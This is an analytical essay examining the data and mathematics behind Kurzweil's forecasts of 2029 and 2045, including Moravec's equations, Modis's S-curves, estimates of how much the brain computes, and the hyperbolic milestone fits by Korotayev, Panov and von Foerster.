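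In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil extends the chart to 2023, using the best price-performance achieved by programmable computers since 1939. He reports that a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing as it did in 2005, after inflation. That is 13.5 doublings in about eighteen years, or one every 16 months. His earlier formula required nearly 18 doublings, an increase of about 220,000 times, so growth since 2005 has fallen short by a factor of about 20. *Halfway to the Singularity* compares levels instead of growth and finds that by 2023 Kurzweil's own data were two orders of magnitude below the 10^16 he had forecast.

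An 11,200-fold increase is still extraordinary, but by Kurzweil's own figures, doubling times did not keep getting shorter, as his case for a double exponential required. In both 2001 and 2005, he reported a doubling time of one year, and the average since then has been longer. The new book describes the trend as exponential and the plot as a "roughly straight line" on a logarithmic scale, whereas the 2001 essay had presented it as a surprise that the line was not straight.

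Other people's estimates of the doubling time vary with what they count. *Super exponential versus exponential growth in compute price* acknowledges recent analyses that put it at two to three years, but argues that they are a poor guide to the future. It adds a 2023 graphics card, the AMD RX 7600, to Kurzweil's old chart and concludes that the trend has continued.

Part of the disagreement arises because the chart follows only the best machine of each period. *Moore's Law over 125 Years* (2023), an investor's update of the same chart, notes that thousands of machines lie below the frontier, including everything Intel had made in the previous 13 years. The frontier had moved from general-purpose processors to graphics processors and then to chips designed for neural networks. A series that switches to the best new design will grow faster than one that follows a typical product. These switches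 are real progress for anyone who wants to run neural networks, but they also change what counts as a calculation.

Independent long-run series help show whether the growth rate depends on Kurzweil's choice of machines. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* surveys several, including one by the economist William Nordhaus. He tracked the inflation-adjusted cost of a standard set of operations and calculated a separate growth rate for each epoch. AI Impacts warns that the scale on one of his charts seems to differ from other sources by seven orders of magnitude, so growth rates are safer to compare than levels. In another series, AI Impacts finds a tenfold improvement about every four years during the 1980s and 1990s, or a doubling about every 14 months, which is close to Kurzweil's formula for the same decades.

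This and the 16-month doubling time that Kurzweil's latest figures imply for 2005 to 2023 suggest that growth has been fast but fairly steady for about forty years. The full chart bends because growth was slower in the first half of the twentieth century. A gradual acceleration would produce that bend, but so would a single jump when electronics replaced moving parts, followed by steady exponential growth. Only the gradual acceleration gives a reason to expect doubling times to keep getting shorter.

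### Why computers should speed up their own improvement

Kurzweil expects the acceleration to continue because of his "law of accelerating returns", which holds that an evolutionary process uses the products of each stage to create the next, and therefore speeds up. For example, engineers designed the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand, but now they use existing computers to design new ones. Kurzweil applies the law to all technology, citing examples such as DNA sequencing, data storage and the number of Internet hosts. *Review of Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* objects that the examples look cherry-picked and that many technologies have violated the law.

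The mathematical version has three variables. V is the computing power that a fixed sum buys, W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and t is time. The feedback between knowledge and computing power then takes two equations:

V = c₁W

dW/dt = c₂V

Putting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W, whose solution is an ordinary exponential:

W = W₀ e^(c₁c₂t)

To get faster growth, Kurzweil multiplies V by the resources that people devote to computing, N, which also grow exponentially:

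N = c₃ e^(c₄t)

dW/dt = c₂NV = c₁c₂c₃ e^(c₄t) W

Dividing by W shows that the percentage growth rate of knowledge is c₁c₂c₃e^(c₄t), which itself grows exponentially. Integrating gives the double exponential:

W = W₀ exp[(c₁c₂c₃/c₄) e^(c₄t)]

This is the solution in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, from 2005. The 2001 essay has the same assumptions, but its solution is wrong. Its final formula raises a constant to a multiple of t and then raises the result to another multiple of t. That equals a constant raised to a multiple of t², so its growth rate increases linearly with t. The formula grows faster than an exponential, but it isn't a double exponential, although Kurzweil calls it one.

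The corrected model has a more serious problem, which is that it conflicts with Kurzweil's own data. In the model, the percentage growth rate of computing rises exactly as fast as resources do. In the fitted formula, that growth rate rises by 1.2 percent a year, so resources should also have grown by 1.2 percent a year, roughly doubling between 1945 and 2005. Yet Kurzweil says that the computer industry of the 1940s was "a handful" of projects and that by 2005 it had revenues of more than a trillion dollars a year. Under the model, that much extra money should have made progress accelerate far more than it did. Either extra resources have sharply diminishing effects, or improvements became harder to find and absorbed most of the money, and the equations include neither possibility.

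People had raised the same doubts about a similar model before Kurzweil's essay appeared. In a 1999 mailing-list exchange titled *Re: Hans Moravec*, Hal Finney objected that the growth of knowledge was unlikely to stay proportional to total computing power. He expected diminishing returns, as well as losses from coordinating more and more computers and people. Another participant replied that such exercises were an attempt to reinvent fifty years of economic research on growth.

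### Moravec's version, and how much depends on one assumption

The model under discussion was by Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, assumed that each new piece of knowledge multiplies computing power, where Kurzweil's model has it only add to the total. One innovation might halve the computation a task needs, another might double the speed of the circuits, and together they make the machine four times as effective. In suitable units,

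V = e^W

If only people produce knowledge (W), at a steady rate, then W = t and computing power (V) is e^t, which is ordinary exponential growth. If computers produce it at a rate proportional to their power, then dW/dt = e^W and V = −1/t. Computing power then rises slowly while t is far below zero and becomes infinite at t = 0. Moravec considered a mixture most realistic, with people working steadily while computers gradually overtake them (dW/dt = 1 + V). Computing power also becomes infinite at a finite date in this case.

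Kurzweil agrees that innovations generally multiply one another's effects, and calls his assumption conservative for that reason, but he leaves multiplication out of his equations. Including it would have given him the infinity that Moravec obtained, which Kurzweil rejects.

Moravec also doubted the assumption, calling it "surely too optimistic", because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete and because searching a growing store of knowledge takes more and more computation. He then weakened the assumption step by step and was surprised by how far he could go before the infinity disappeared. If the power of each computer and the number of computers both grow in proportion to knowledge, W, then total power grows as W². Knowledge then follows the tangent function, which still becomes infinite at a finite time.

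A later note, *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 2003), shows that W becomes infinite in finite time if its growth is proportional to W raised to any power above one. A power as low as 1.01 only delays this.

| Growth of knowledge, dW/dt | Solution starting from W = 1 | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| W^0.5 | (1 + t/2)² | keeps growing, at an ever lower percentage rate |
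| W | e^t | exponential growth |
| W(1 + ln W) | exp(e^t − 1) | double exponential growth |
| W^1.01 | [100/(100 − t)]^100 | infinite at t = 100 |
| W² | 1/(1 − t) | infinite at t = 1 |

The first row isn't in Moravec's notes. It illustrates Finney's objection, since a power below one means each addition to knowledge helps proportionally less than the last.

Kurzweil's second argument for the double exponential uses the third row. He argues that a network with n users is worth about n log n, because each user gains less from each additional member, and he applies the same rule to knowledge. He rejects the estimate that a network's value grows as n², which he says exaggerates what each user gains. He may be right about networks, but nobody has measured which row describes knowledge. According to *Machines of Loving Grace*, Kurzweil treats the law as proof that the Singularity is inevitable.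 The equations can't prove that, because small changes to them turn acceleration into a slowdown or an infinity.

### Does a new technology always take over?

All these equations also lack a ceiling, though Kurzweil agrees that every particular technology has one. He describes each paradigm as an S-curve. As the paradigm matures, money moves into research on its successor, which is usually already in use in some niche. In the 1950s, engineers kept shrinking vacuum tubes until they could shrink them no further. Transistors were by then well established in portable radios, and around 1960 they replaced vacuum tubes in computers. Kurzweil argues that each new S-curve rises faster and higher than the last, and that together the curves produce continuing exponential growth.

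Kurzweil thinks technology escapes the limits that stop an animal population from growing, because the resources technology draws on are "relatively unbounded". Each generation of tools helps to build the next, and human ingenuity and changing markets keep supplying new options. He accepts that matter and energy set a final limit on computation but doesn't expect us to come near it this century.

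Kurzweil places the transistor around 1947 and the integrated circuit around 1958, and in 2001 he expected Moore's law to end no later than 2019. By those dates, the transistor paradigm lasted about 11 years and the integrated circuit would last up to about 61. The integrated circuit did climb higher. By his formula, price-performance rose by one and a half powers of ten between 1947 and 1958 and by more than eight between 1958 and 2000. But rapid replacement of paradigms can't explain the acceleration of those decades, because most of it happened within a single, unusually long-lived one.

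The record of replacements is also short, with only four between the five paradigms, the last in the 1960s. Kurzweil expected three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes, to become the sixth paradigm when flat chips ran out of room, but in 2024 he was still describing the successors to transistors as a future development. The recent moves to graphics processors and neural-network chips kept price-performance rising, which supports his general point about ingenuity. But these are new designs for integrated circuits, and he most needs an example of a technology replacing the integrated circuit itself, which has not happened yet.

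Modis replies that the small S-curves in a cascade add up to a larger S-curve, the envelope, which also levels off. His examples are the discovery of the stable chemical elements, which took three centuries and came in four phases, and the building of Italy's railways, which came in three waves. Both had an obvious limit from the beginning, because there are only so many stable elements and places in Italy that need a railway. The examples show that a cascade can level off, but no one can point in advance to a comparable limit for computing.

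Modis also offers a way to detect the envelope without seeing it. In his construction the small S-curves last longest in the middle of the large one and are shorter towards both ends. One can therefore estimate how far a technology has come from the lifetimes of successive products:

| Product lifetime, relative to the longest | Share of the ceiling reached, before the midpoint | Share of the ceiling reached, after the midpoint |
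|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.70 | 31.4% | 68.6% |
| 0.41 | 20.0% | 80.0% |
| 0.30 | 12.8% | 87.2% |
| 0.24 | 9.1% | 90.9% |
| 0.17 | 3.1% | 96.9% |

Modis imagines a labourer who loads computers onto trucks and notices that the names on the boxes change three times as often as they used to. The labourer could conclude from that alone that the technology is about 87 percent exhausted.

Modis tried the method on Microsoft Windows. Windows XP had gone the longest before a successor appeared. Vista lasted 57 percent as long as XP, and Windows 7 would last 53 percent as long if Windows 8 arrived in 2012, which it did. Modis concluded that Windows was between 69 and 80 percent exhausted and would reach the end of its growth by the late 2020s. But Windows 10, released in 2015, went more than six years without a successor, longer than XP. By Modis's rule, that moves the midpoint from XP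 to Windows 10 and puts Windows back at 50 percent exhausted. The method depends on identifying the longest lifetime, which nobody can do with certainty until the series has ended.

It also conflicts with Modis's reading of the milestones. In the product table, shrinking intervals after the longest one are a sign of exhaustion. In the history of the universe, the longest interval, six billion years, came near the beginning, and the intervals have shrunk almost without interruption since. The table would put history far beyond 97 percent of its ceiling, whereas Modis's fit puts it at the midpoint. The two methods disagree because they make different assumptions about step size. In the fit, Modis treats all milestones as equally important, so shorter intervals mean faster change. In his cascade, the steps shrink along with the lifetimes, so shorter intervals mean that less is left to do. In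 Kurzweil's cascade, the lifetimes get shorter but the steps get larger. The milestone series can't show which assumption is right because it has no measure of step size.

World population shows why it is hard to infer an envelope from a single S-curve. Modis fitted a logistic to population since 1900 and got a ceiling below 10 billion. When he fitted one to population since the time of Christ, he got a ceiling of 1.75 trillion around the year 2700, with an uncertainty of plus or minus 75 percent. He takes seriously the possibility that today's levelling off is one step in that much larger curve. If so, a technology could also level off for decades and still have most of its growth ahead.

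Both men accept that there is a final ceiling, so their disagreement is about how high it is. Culpepper (2015), in *Ultimate Constraint and the Probability of Singularity*, complains that Modis never properly explains what imposes it. In Verhulst's population equation, the ceiling represents limits on food, water and space. Culpepper argues that technology has no equivalent because imagination is unlimited. That doesn't follow for computing, which needs energy and materials however imaginative its designers are. But the complaint is partly fair, because Modis never derives a ceiling from any particular shortage.

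Modis comes closest with an argument about demand. He expects people to stop wanting faster computers, just as they stopped wanting faster cars and thinner pocket calculators. He therefore thinks computing will fall at least 25 orders of magnitude short of the 10^50 calculations per second that he cites as Kurzweil's ultimate figure. A shortfall of exactly 25 orders would put the ceiling at 10^25, a billion times Kurzweil's estimate for a human brain. That would leave ample room for human-level machines, but not for everything Kurzweil forecasts, since he expects $1,000 to buy 10^26 calculations per second by around 2049.

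## How are the dates 2029 and 2045 obtained from the computing curve?

To predict when machines will match people, Kurzweil needs both his computing curve and an estimate of how many calculations per second a human brain performs. His hardware date is the year in which $1,000 buys that much computing. He adds about ten years for software to get to 2029. He gets 2045 by comparing the computing power of all the computers produced in a year with that of all human brains combined.

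### How much does a brain compute?

Nobody can measure a brain's computing power directly, so most estimates start from a small part that engineers can imitate and scale it up. Moravec chose the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. It detects edges and movement at about a million points in an image, ten times a second. Robot vision programs need about 100 computer instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes

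10^6 points × 10 per second × 100 instructions = 10^9 instructions per second

In the 1980s Moravec scaled this up by the number of neurons and got 10^13 for the whole brain, the figure in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that he expected a $10,000 computer to have that much power by about 2020 or 2030. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), Moravec scaled by size instead. A brain is about 100,000 times as large as a retina, which gives 10^14, and he expected cheap machines to reach that level in the 2020s. The results differ because, by his figures, the retina has about ten times as many neurons per unit of volume as the whole brain.

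Moravec called the extrapolation risky but found some support for it in chess. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had about a thirtieth of the computing power Moravec attributed to a human brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a similar fraction of his brainpower to chess. That fraction is a guess, so the comparison is only a rough check.

In 2005 Kurzweil added two estimates. The neuroscientist Lloyd Watts had written software that locates sounds by the difference between their arrival times at two ears, and he estimated that doing this as well as a person takes 10^11 calculations per second. The brain regions responsible contain at least 0.1 percent of the brain's neurons, so the whole brain would need about 10^14. The other estimate came from a University of Texas simulation of 10,000 neurons in the cerebellum, a region that coordinates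 movement. The simulation needed about 10^4 calculations per second for each neuron, or 10^15 for a brain of 10^11 neurons.

Kurzweil took the agreement between these estimates as a sign that they were about right, and used 10^16 to be cautious. But the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because all three methods start from a brain region whose function is well understood and assume that the rest of the brain needs as much computation per gram or per neuron. If language and reasoning work differently, the three estimates could all be wrong in the same direction.

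The figure of 10^16 is for a machine that does what a brain does, by any method. Kurzweil gave a higher figure, 10^19 calculations per second, for copying a particular person's mind, which might require a model of every neuron. He multiplied 10^11 neurons by 1,000 connections each and by 200 signals per second, and rounded the result to 10^16 signals per second. He then multiplied by 1,000, because simulating each signal in detail takes about 1,000 calculations.

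*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) is the most thorough later study. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and compared four methods. One counts the operations needed to model the brain's mechanisms, and another scales up from a region that machines can already imitate, as Moravec did. The third derives an upper limit from the brain's energy use, and the last works from how much information the brain's parts exchange. Carlsmith found estimates between 10^13 and 10^17 floating-point operations per second plausible. He thought 10^15 was more likely than not to be enough, and put the chance that a machine would need more than 10^21 at under 10 percent. A floating-point operation is a calculation with decimal numbers, which isn't quite the same as Moravec's instruction, but the difference hardly matters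 for estimates this rough.

Kurzweil's 2024 book lowers his estimate for the brain to 10^14, according to *Will our children become cyborgs?*, a review by the blogger polymath07 (2024). That is Moravec's 1998 figure and a hundredth of the one Kurzweil used in 2005. The reduction almost exactly offsets the hundredfold shortfall in price-performance by 2023. His 2001 prediction that $1,000 of computing would match a brain by that year therefore came true on his new estimate, although it failed on his old one. The lower estimate may well be better, but a hardware forecast is hard to test if the estimate of the brain's capacity can change by a factor of 100.

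### From hardware to 2029

The computing chart in *The Singularity Is Near* reaches 10^16 calculations per second for $1,000 in 2025. Kurzweil moved this date up to about 2020 because chips designed for one repetitive task can be a thousand times as cost-effective as general-purpose ones, which he counted as a gain of eight years, and because networks could use the idle time of computers on the Internet for another factor of 100 to 1,000. By his own conversion of factors into years, the two gains together would save 13 to 15 years, so the 2020 estimate allows for much of that gain not being achieved.

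Kurzweil also checked the date against an estimate of human memory capacity. An expert knows about 100,000 "chunks" in a field, such as the board positions a chess master recognises. Kurzweil assumed that these chunks are 1 percent of what a person knows and that each takes a million bits to store. That gives 10^13 bits, and he expected $1,000 to buy that much memory by about 2018.

Hardware of this kind would be useless without the right software, which Kurzweil expected to take about a decade longer. His plan was to reverse-engineer the brain, which means finding out how each region works and writing programs that do the same job. He argued that brain scanning and modelling were improving exponentially and would reveal the principles behind the full range of human thought. A timeline of his forecasts in Computerwoche, a German computing magazine, gives 2020 for the hardware, 2025 for computers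 that can simulate an entire brain, and 2030 for human-level machine intelligence.

Kurzweil's decade for software is a judgement about how fast neuroscience would move and does not come from a fitted curve. Moravec also expected cheap machines to have the computing power of a brain in the 2020s, but his *Rise of the Robots* predicts that robots with such computers would start to rival human intelligence by 2050. That allows two or three decades for software, where Kurzweil allowed one.

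The date of 2029 is also older than the calculation in the 2005 book. Kurzweil first published it in 1999, in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, as the year by which a computer would pass the Turing test. He kept it when he moved his hardware date from 2023, in the 2001 essay, to 2020, in the 2005 book, which increased the time left for software from six years to nine. He kept it again in the 2024 book, where he attributes the recent advances in AI to neural networks with many layers, which learn from examples and only roughly resemble a brain. Engineers built these networks without first working out how each brain region functions. If AI reaches human level in 2029, as he forecast, it will have done so by a different route from the one he described in 2005.

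### The arithmetic behind 2045

For 2045 Kurzweil counts all the computing power that the world will produce in a year. AI Impacts breaks the argument into steps with references to the book's pages, and the figures work out as follows:

| | Early 2030s | Mid-2040s |
|---|---|---|
| Calculations per second that $1,000 buys | 10^17 | 10^26 |
| Yearly spending on computing | $10^12 | $10^12 |
| Calculations per second produced in a year | 10^26 | 10^35 |
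| All human brains (10^10 people × 10^16) | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| Machines produced in a year, relative to all brains | 1 | 1 billion |

A trillion dollars is a billion times $1,000, so the third row is the first row multiplied by 10^9. Kurzweil took yearly spending of about $100 billion in 2005 and assumed that it would grow to $1 trillion by 2030. He sets the Singularity at 2045 because the machine intelligence created in that year would be "one billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today". The machines made in a single year would already equal all human brains in the early 2030s, but he thinks that this would not yet be a profound enough expansion of intelligence.

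The multiplication is correct, but the first row is hard to reconcile with Kurzweil's other forecasts. Growth from 10^17 in about 2032 to 10^26 in 2045 requires 30 doublings in 13 years. That is one every five months, more than twice as fast as the one-year doubling he reported in 2005. He adds that special-purpose chips and idle computers would probably raise the earlier figure to 10^20. Each doubling would then take about eight months, which is closer to the acceleration he predicts, but he doesn't say whether the figure for the 2040s includes the same increase. Elsewhere in the chapter, he expects $1,000 to match about a thousand brains by 2030. That would be 10^19, a hundred times the table's figure of 10^17.

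Kurzweil is a little inconsistent about when $1,000 will buy 10^26 calculations per second. The 2001 essay gives a date around 2049, and the 2005 book gives the mid-2040s on one page and "by 2050" on another. The difference is small for a forecast made forty years ahead, but it means the curve doesn't identify 2045 specifically.

The factor of one billion also doesn't come from the curve. With a factor of one million, the same reasoning would give a date in the late 2030s. In the same chapter, Kurzweil describes the Singularity as an expansion by a factor of trillions, which would give a date after 2045.

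The arithmetic also leaves out the process that is supposed to cause the Singularity. Kurzweil expects machines to gain access to their own design and improve themselves in ever faster cycles, until people without enhanced brains can't follow. That process might start well before 2045 or never. The calculation's only inputs are the price of computing, spending on it and an estimate of the brain's computing power, so we can't use it to predict which will happen.

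### How far an error moves the dates

If the true brain figure is k times the estimate, the hardware date moves by

delay = doubling time × log₂ k

For k = 10 this is 3.3 doubling times. Kurzweil did a similar calculation in 2005 and concluded that the Singularity didn't depend on an accurate estimate of the brain's computing power. He expected a delay of only about eight years if his estimate was too low by a factor of 1,000, about fifteen years for a factor of a million, and about twenty-one for a factor of a billion. These figures assume doubling times of nearly ten months at first and about seven months by the end. With the 16-month doubling time reported in his 2024 book, the delays would be 13, 27 and 40 years.

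The next table shows when $1,000 would buy as much computing as a brain performs, starting from the 10^14 calculations per second it bought in 2023. The one-year doubling time is the one Kurzweil reported in 2001 and 2005, and the three-year one is the slow end of recent estimates by others. For comparison, polymath07 measured an average doubling time of 18.4 months over eighty years on the chart in the 2024 book.

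| Calculations per second in a brain | Basis | Doubling every year | Every 16 months | Every 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | Moravec, 1980s | before 2023 | before 2023 | before 2023 |
| 10^14 | Moravec, 1998; Kurzweil, 2024 | 2023 | 2023 | 2023 |
| 10^15 | Carlsmith, probably enough | 2026 | 2027 | 2033 |
| 10^16 | Kurzweil, 2005 | 2030 | 2032 | 2043 |
| 10^17 | Carlsmith, top of the plausible range | 2033 | 2036 | 2053 |
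| 10^19 | Kurzweil, 2005, copying a person's mind | 2040 | 2045 | 2073 |
| 10^21 | Carlsmith, under 10 percent chance of needing more | 2046 | 2054 | 2093 |

By most of the estimates, the hardware that the 2029 forecast requires is thus either already here or, if prices keep falling fast, due within a few years. With a three-year doubling time, Kurzweil's own 2005 estimate would put its arrival in the 2040s. The starting point is also uncertain, because the last two machines on the 2024 chart are Google's TPUs, neural-network chips that customers can rent but not buy. polymath07 notes that their positions on the chart therefore had to be worked out.

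The forecast date depends as much on the assumed budget as on the estimate of the brain's computing power. Kurzweil chose $1,000 because that is roughly what a personal computer costs, and Moravec's forecast from the 1980s used $10,000. A company that spends $1 billion can buy a million times as much computing as a person with $1,000, which is equivalent to 20 doublings, or between 20 and 60 years in the table. Even if the target is 10^21 calculations per second, such a company would not have to wait for prices to fall much. Kurzweil also distinguished between budgets in 2005, when he expected supercomputers to reach 10^16 calculations per second early in the 2010s.

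The 2045 date is much more sensitive to the doubling time. In 2023, $1,000 bought about a trillionth of the 10^26 calculations per second that the argument requires, so the computing that $1,000 buys must double 40 more times. With a doubling every 16 months and spending of $1 trillion a year, that would take until about 2076, or 2067 with the lower brain estimate of 10^14. Even doubling every year would give 2063, or 2056 with the lower estimate. Spending ten times as much would save 3.3 doublings. The forecast therefore depends on doubling times getting much shorter, or on far more spending than Kurzweil assumed.

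### How Kurzweil has stated the dates

The years have stayed the same for over two decades, while the descriptions of what will happen in them have changed:

| Year of statement | 2029 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | A computer passes the Turing test | |
| 2005 | A computer passes the Turing test | The machine intelligence created that year is a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence |
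| 2024 | A computer passes the Turing test; AI reaches human level | People who have merged with AI are millions of times as intelligent |

A 2025 profile by the carmaker Porsche repeats the dates, with "human level" as the description for 2029.

The 2024 version of the 2045 forecast is easier to meet. On the lower brain estimate, a millionfold increase in a person's computing power would bring it to 10^20 calculations per second, which would cost about $11,000 in 2045 if prices keep halving every 16 months. The newer forecast therefore doesn't need computing prices to fall any faster, but it does need a way to connect computers to brains that adds to a person's intelligence.

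In his forecast for 2029, Kurzweil treats passing the Turing test, human-level machine intelligence and general AI as one achievement, although they are different. In the Turing test, judges exchange text messages with a machine and with people and try to tell which is which. Kurzweil holds that passing a valid version would require a person's command of language and common sense, and he has a bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor under stricter rules than usual. To show how opinion has moved towards him, he cites a 2018 survey in which AI experts expected "human-level machine intelligence" around 2060. He compares this with the forecasting website Metaculus, where the consensus on general AI matched his date in May 2022 and later moved to as early as 2026. General AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually means a system that can handle most kinds of intellectual work.

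A machine could pass the Turing test by holding a convincing conversation and still be unable to run a laboratory or repair a boiler, so it would fall short of Kurzweil's broader standard of doing everything that any human being can do. A machine could also meet the broader standard and fail the test. Kurzweil points out that a machine that instantly solved any mathematics problem would reveal that it was not human, so it would have to appear less capable to pass. He concludes that any AI able to pass will already be far beyond the best people in most fields, which explains why he uses "Turing test" and "human level" interchangeably. That conclusion is a prediction about the order in which abilities will arrive. A machine that passed the test without the wider abilities would satisfy his 1999 forecast but not the broader one.

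## Why do other fits to the same milestones point to the late 2020s?

The year 2029 also turns up in an analysis that uses no data on computers. Korotayev took the canonical milestones, leaving out the Big Bang as Kurzweil had done, and found that their pace follows a hyperbola that becomes infinite in 2029. He got 2027 from a separate list by the Russian physicist Alexander Panov, and Heinz von Foerster's population curve of 1960 becomes infinite in November 2026. Korotayev thinks the dates mean that a very long acceleration is ending, and he doesn't expect runaway change in any of these years.

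### From gaps to a rate

Kurzweil plotted the gap between each event and the next. Korotayev followed Panov in dividing one by that gap, which gives a rate in milestones per year. Modis calls this same number the change per milestone, so he and Korotayev fitted curves to the same vertical values. On the horizontal axis, Modis used the milestone's number, while Korotayev used the years left until a singularity date.

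Nobody knows that date in advance, so Korotayev had to find it as part of the fit. For any trial date T*, one can work out how long before T* each milestone happened and fit a power law to the rates:

y = C / (T* − t)^β

Here y is the number of milestones per year and t is the calendar year. Korotayev varied T* until the curve came as close as possible to the points, and got

y = 2.054 / (2029 − t)^1.003

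The curve accounts for 99.89 percent of the variation (R-squared = 0.9989), although data of this kind easily produce high R-squared values. The exponent is so close to 1 that he dropped it, leaving a plain hyperbola, y = 2.054/(2029 − t).

With 2.054 rounded down to 2, the formula gives a pace of one milestone per century in 1829, when 200 years are left. The pace is one per millennium with 2,000 years left, and one per billion years with two billion years left.

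The table compares some gaps in Modis's list with those on the hyperbola, where each gap is the number of years left until 2029 divided by 2.054.

| From milestone | Years to the next, in the list | Years to the next, on the hyperbola |
|---|---|---|
| Solar system, first life | 1.9 billion | 1.95 billion |
| Multicellular life | 570 million | 487 million |
| Stone tools | 1.6 million | 1.07 million |
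| Wheel, writing | 2,470 | 2,400 |
| Renaissance | 316 | 277 |
| Industrial revolution | 123 | 123 |
| Modern physics, electricity | 50 | 63 |
| DNA, transistor, nuclear energy | 45 | 38 |

The last row matters for the dispute between Modis and Kurzweil. Modis's exponential gave a gap of 29 years after 1950, and the actual gap of 45 years was his main evidence for a slowdown. Korotayev's hyperbola has no slowdown and gives 38 years. He was free to pick the end date that suited the recent points, so the match is no great success for the hyperbola, but it does show that such a curve can come fairly close to the actual gap.

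Korotayev gives no margin of error for 2029, and it must be wide. Multiplying each gap by 2.054 and adding the result to the year of its milestone gives a separate singularity date. The last four gaps imply 2110, 2030, 2003 and 2042. Adding Kurzweil's personal computer, fourteen years before the Internet, would split the final gap into two, implying 2014 and 2010. The 2029 date is therefore a compromise between dates that differ by decades, and adding this one milestone would make it earlier.

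### Exponential or hyperbolic?

Korotayev objects that Kurzweil wrongly calls this pattern exponential, and the poor fit of an exponential curve supports his objection. In a reprint of the analysis (Korotayev 2025, in *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective*), an exponential in calendar time has an R-squared of only 0.2755 on the same points. It fits badly because it assumes a single percentage growth rate over ten billion years. The fitted curve puts today's pace at about one milestone every 140,000 years.

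The difference between exponential and hyperbolic growth matters for Kurzweil's forecasts. He says that the rate of paradigm shift doubles every ten years, and he holds that figure constant through the twenty-first century, which is exponential growth. On the hyperbola, the pace doubles each time the years remaining fall by half, so doubling takes 100 years from 1829, 14 years from 2001 and 5 years from 2019. Kurzweil's ten-year figure was roughly right when he was writing, but on the curve through his own milestones, the doubling time keeps shrinking.

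Modis's use of the word for his own fit is correct because he counted in milestones instead of years, and an exponential in milestone number is a hyperbola in calendar time. One can therefore compare his fit with Korotayev's. Suppose that each gap is r times as long as the one before, where r is less than 1. If the current gap is g years, the later ones are rg, r²g and so on, and the time from the milestone to the limit is

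T* − t = g + rg + r²g + … = g / (1 − r)

The rate is 1/g, so

y = 1/g = C / (T* − t), where C = 1/(1 − r)

The ratio r of each gap to the one before it is therefore enough to determine the hyperbola's constant, C. Modis's slope of 0.7554 gives r = e^(−0.7554), or about 0.47, and so C = 1.89. Conversely, Korotayev's C of 2.054 gives r = 1 − 1/2.054, or about 0.51. Although they used different coordinates, both men found that each gap is about half as long as the last.

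The equivalence means that Modis had already considered and rejected the pattern that Korotayev's hyperbola describes. Modis's version reaches its limit around 2020 if one counts from 1995. The nine-year gap between 2020 and 2029 comes from fitting the same pattern to the same milestones in two ways.

The constant C is less meaningful than the ratio because it depends on the convention for dating each rate. Korotayev dates each rate to the beginning of its gap. Alexey Fomin, another Russian researcher, found that dating it to the middle brings C closer to 1. If the gaps shrink by an exactly constant ratio, changing the convention doesn't move the singularity date.

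### Panov's list

Korotayev had serious doubts when he first saw such calculations, and he still has many complaints about how Modis and Panov chose, described and dated their milestones. He began to take the lists seriously when he found that the same equation fits both.

Panov works at Lomonosov Moscow State University and first presented his list in November 2003 at an astronomy seminar in Moscow. He and Modis didn't know of each other's work and had no source in common. Modis used works in English, while 18 of Panov's 30 sources were Russian works and another nine were Russian translations. Panov's list has twenty "biospheric revolutions", from the origin of life four billion years ago to the collapse of the communist bloc in 1991. The others include the extinction of the dinosaurs, the first stone tools, the rise of cities, the early Middle Ages, and the information revolution of 1950.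 Between the first mammals and the first modern humans, Panov's events have little in common with Modis's.

Korotayev's method gives the following curve for Panov's list, with an R-squared of 0.9991:

y = 1.886 / (2027 − t)^1.01

The agreement between two such different lists is better evidence for an accelerating pace than either list alone. It is weaker evidence for the date, because the most recent milestones largely determine T*, and that is where the lists are most alike. Both have a milestone in 1950, and the next and final one is in 1991 for Panov and 1995 for Modis. By the simplified formula, Panov's 41-year gap after 1950 alone implies a singularity in 2027, while the gap before 1950 implies 2052. Lists that agree on the milestones in 1950 and the early 1990s will therefore give similar dates, even if they differ on much earlier events.

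Panov had already calculated a singularity date from his own list, and it was 2004. He assumed that each phase of evolution is shorter than the last by a constant factor α:

t_n = T* − T/α^n

Here t_n is the date of revolution number n, and T is the four billion years since life began. Panov found that α was about 2.67, so each phase lasts about 37 percent as long as the one before. Changing the method moves the date by 23 years on a single list, while Korotayev's dates for the two lists are only two years apart.

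Panov's ratio of 0.37 also doesn't match the 0.47 implied by Korotayev's C of 1.886. Much of the difference arises because the 0.47 calculation treats the curve's exponent of 1.01 as 1. The extra 0.01 lowers the curve by 4 percent when decades remain and by 20 percent when billions of years remain. A curve with an exponent of exactly 1 would need a C of roughly 1.65, which implies a ratio of about 0.39. Korotayev's later paper, *Complexity growth patterns in the Big History* (2024), gives the ratio as about a third for both lists. At that ratio, an event 1,500 years before the singularity would be followed by others 500 and 167 years before it. That is near enough for Panov's milestones, but in Modis's list each gap is closer to half of the last.

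### The population curve and 13 November 2026

The third date in the late 2020s is much older. Von Foerster was an Austrian-American researcher in cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines and living things. In November 1960 he and his students Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published an article in the journal *Science* called "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". They had collected 24 estimates of world population from the previous 2,000 years. Fruit flies in a jar stop multiplying when they run short of food and space, but von Foerster and his students argued that people can cooperate to overcome such limits. More people would then mean more cooperation and still faster growth. Their equation was

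N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people alive. The decimal 2026.87 corresponds to 13 November, which was also von Foerster's birthday, as Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026) points out. The margin of error was about five years either way.

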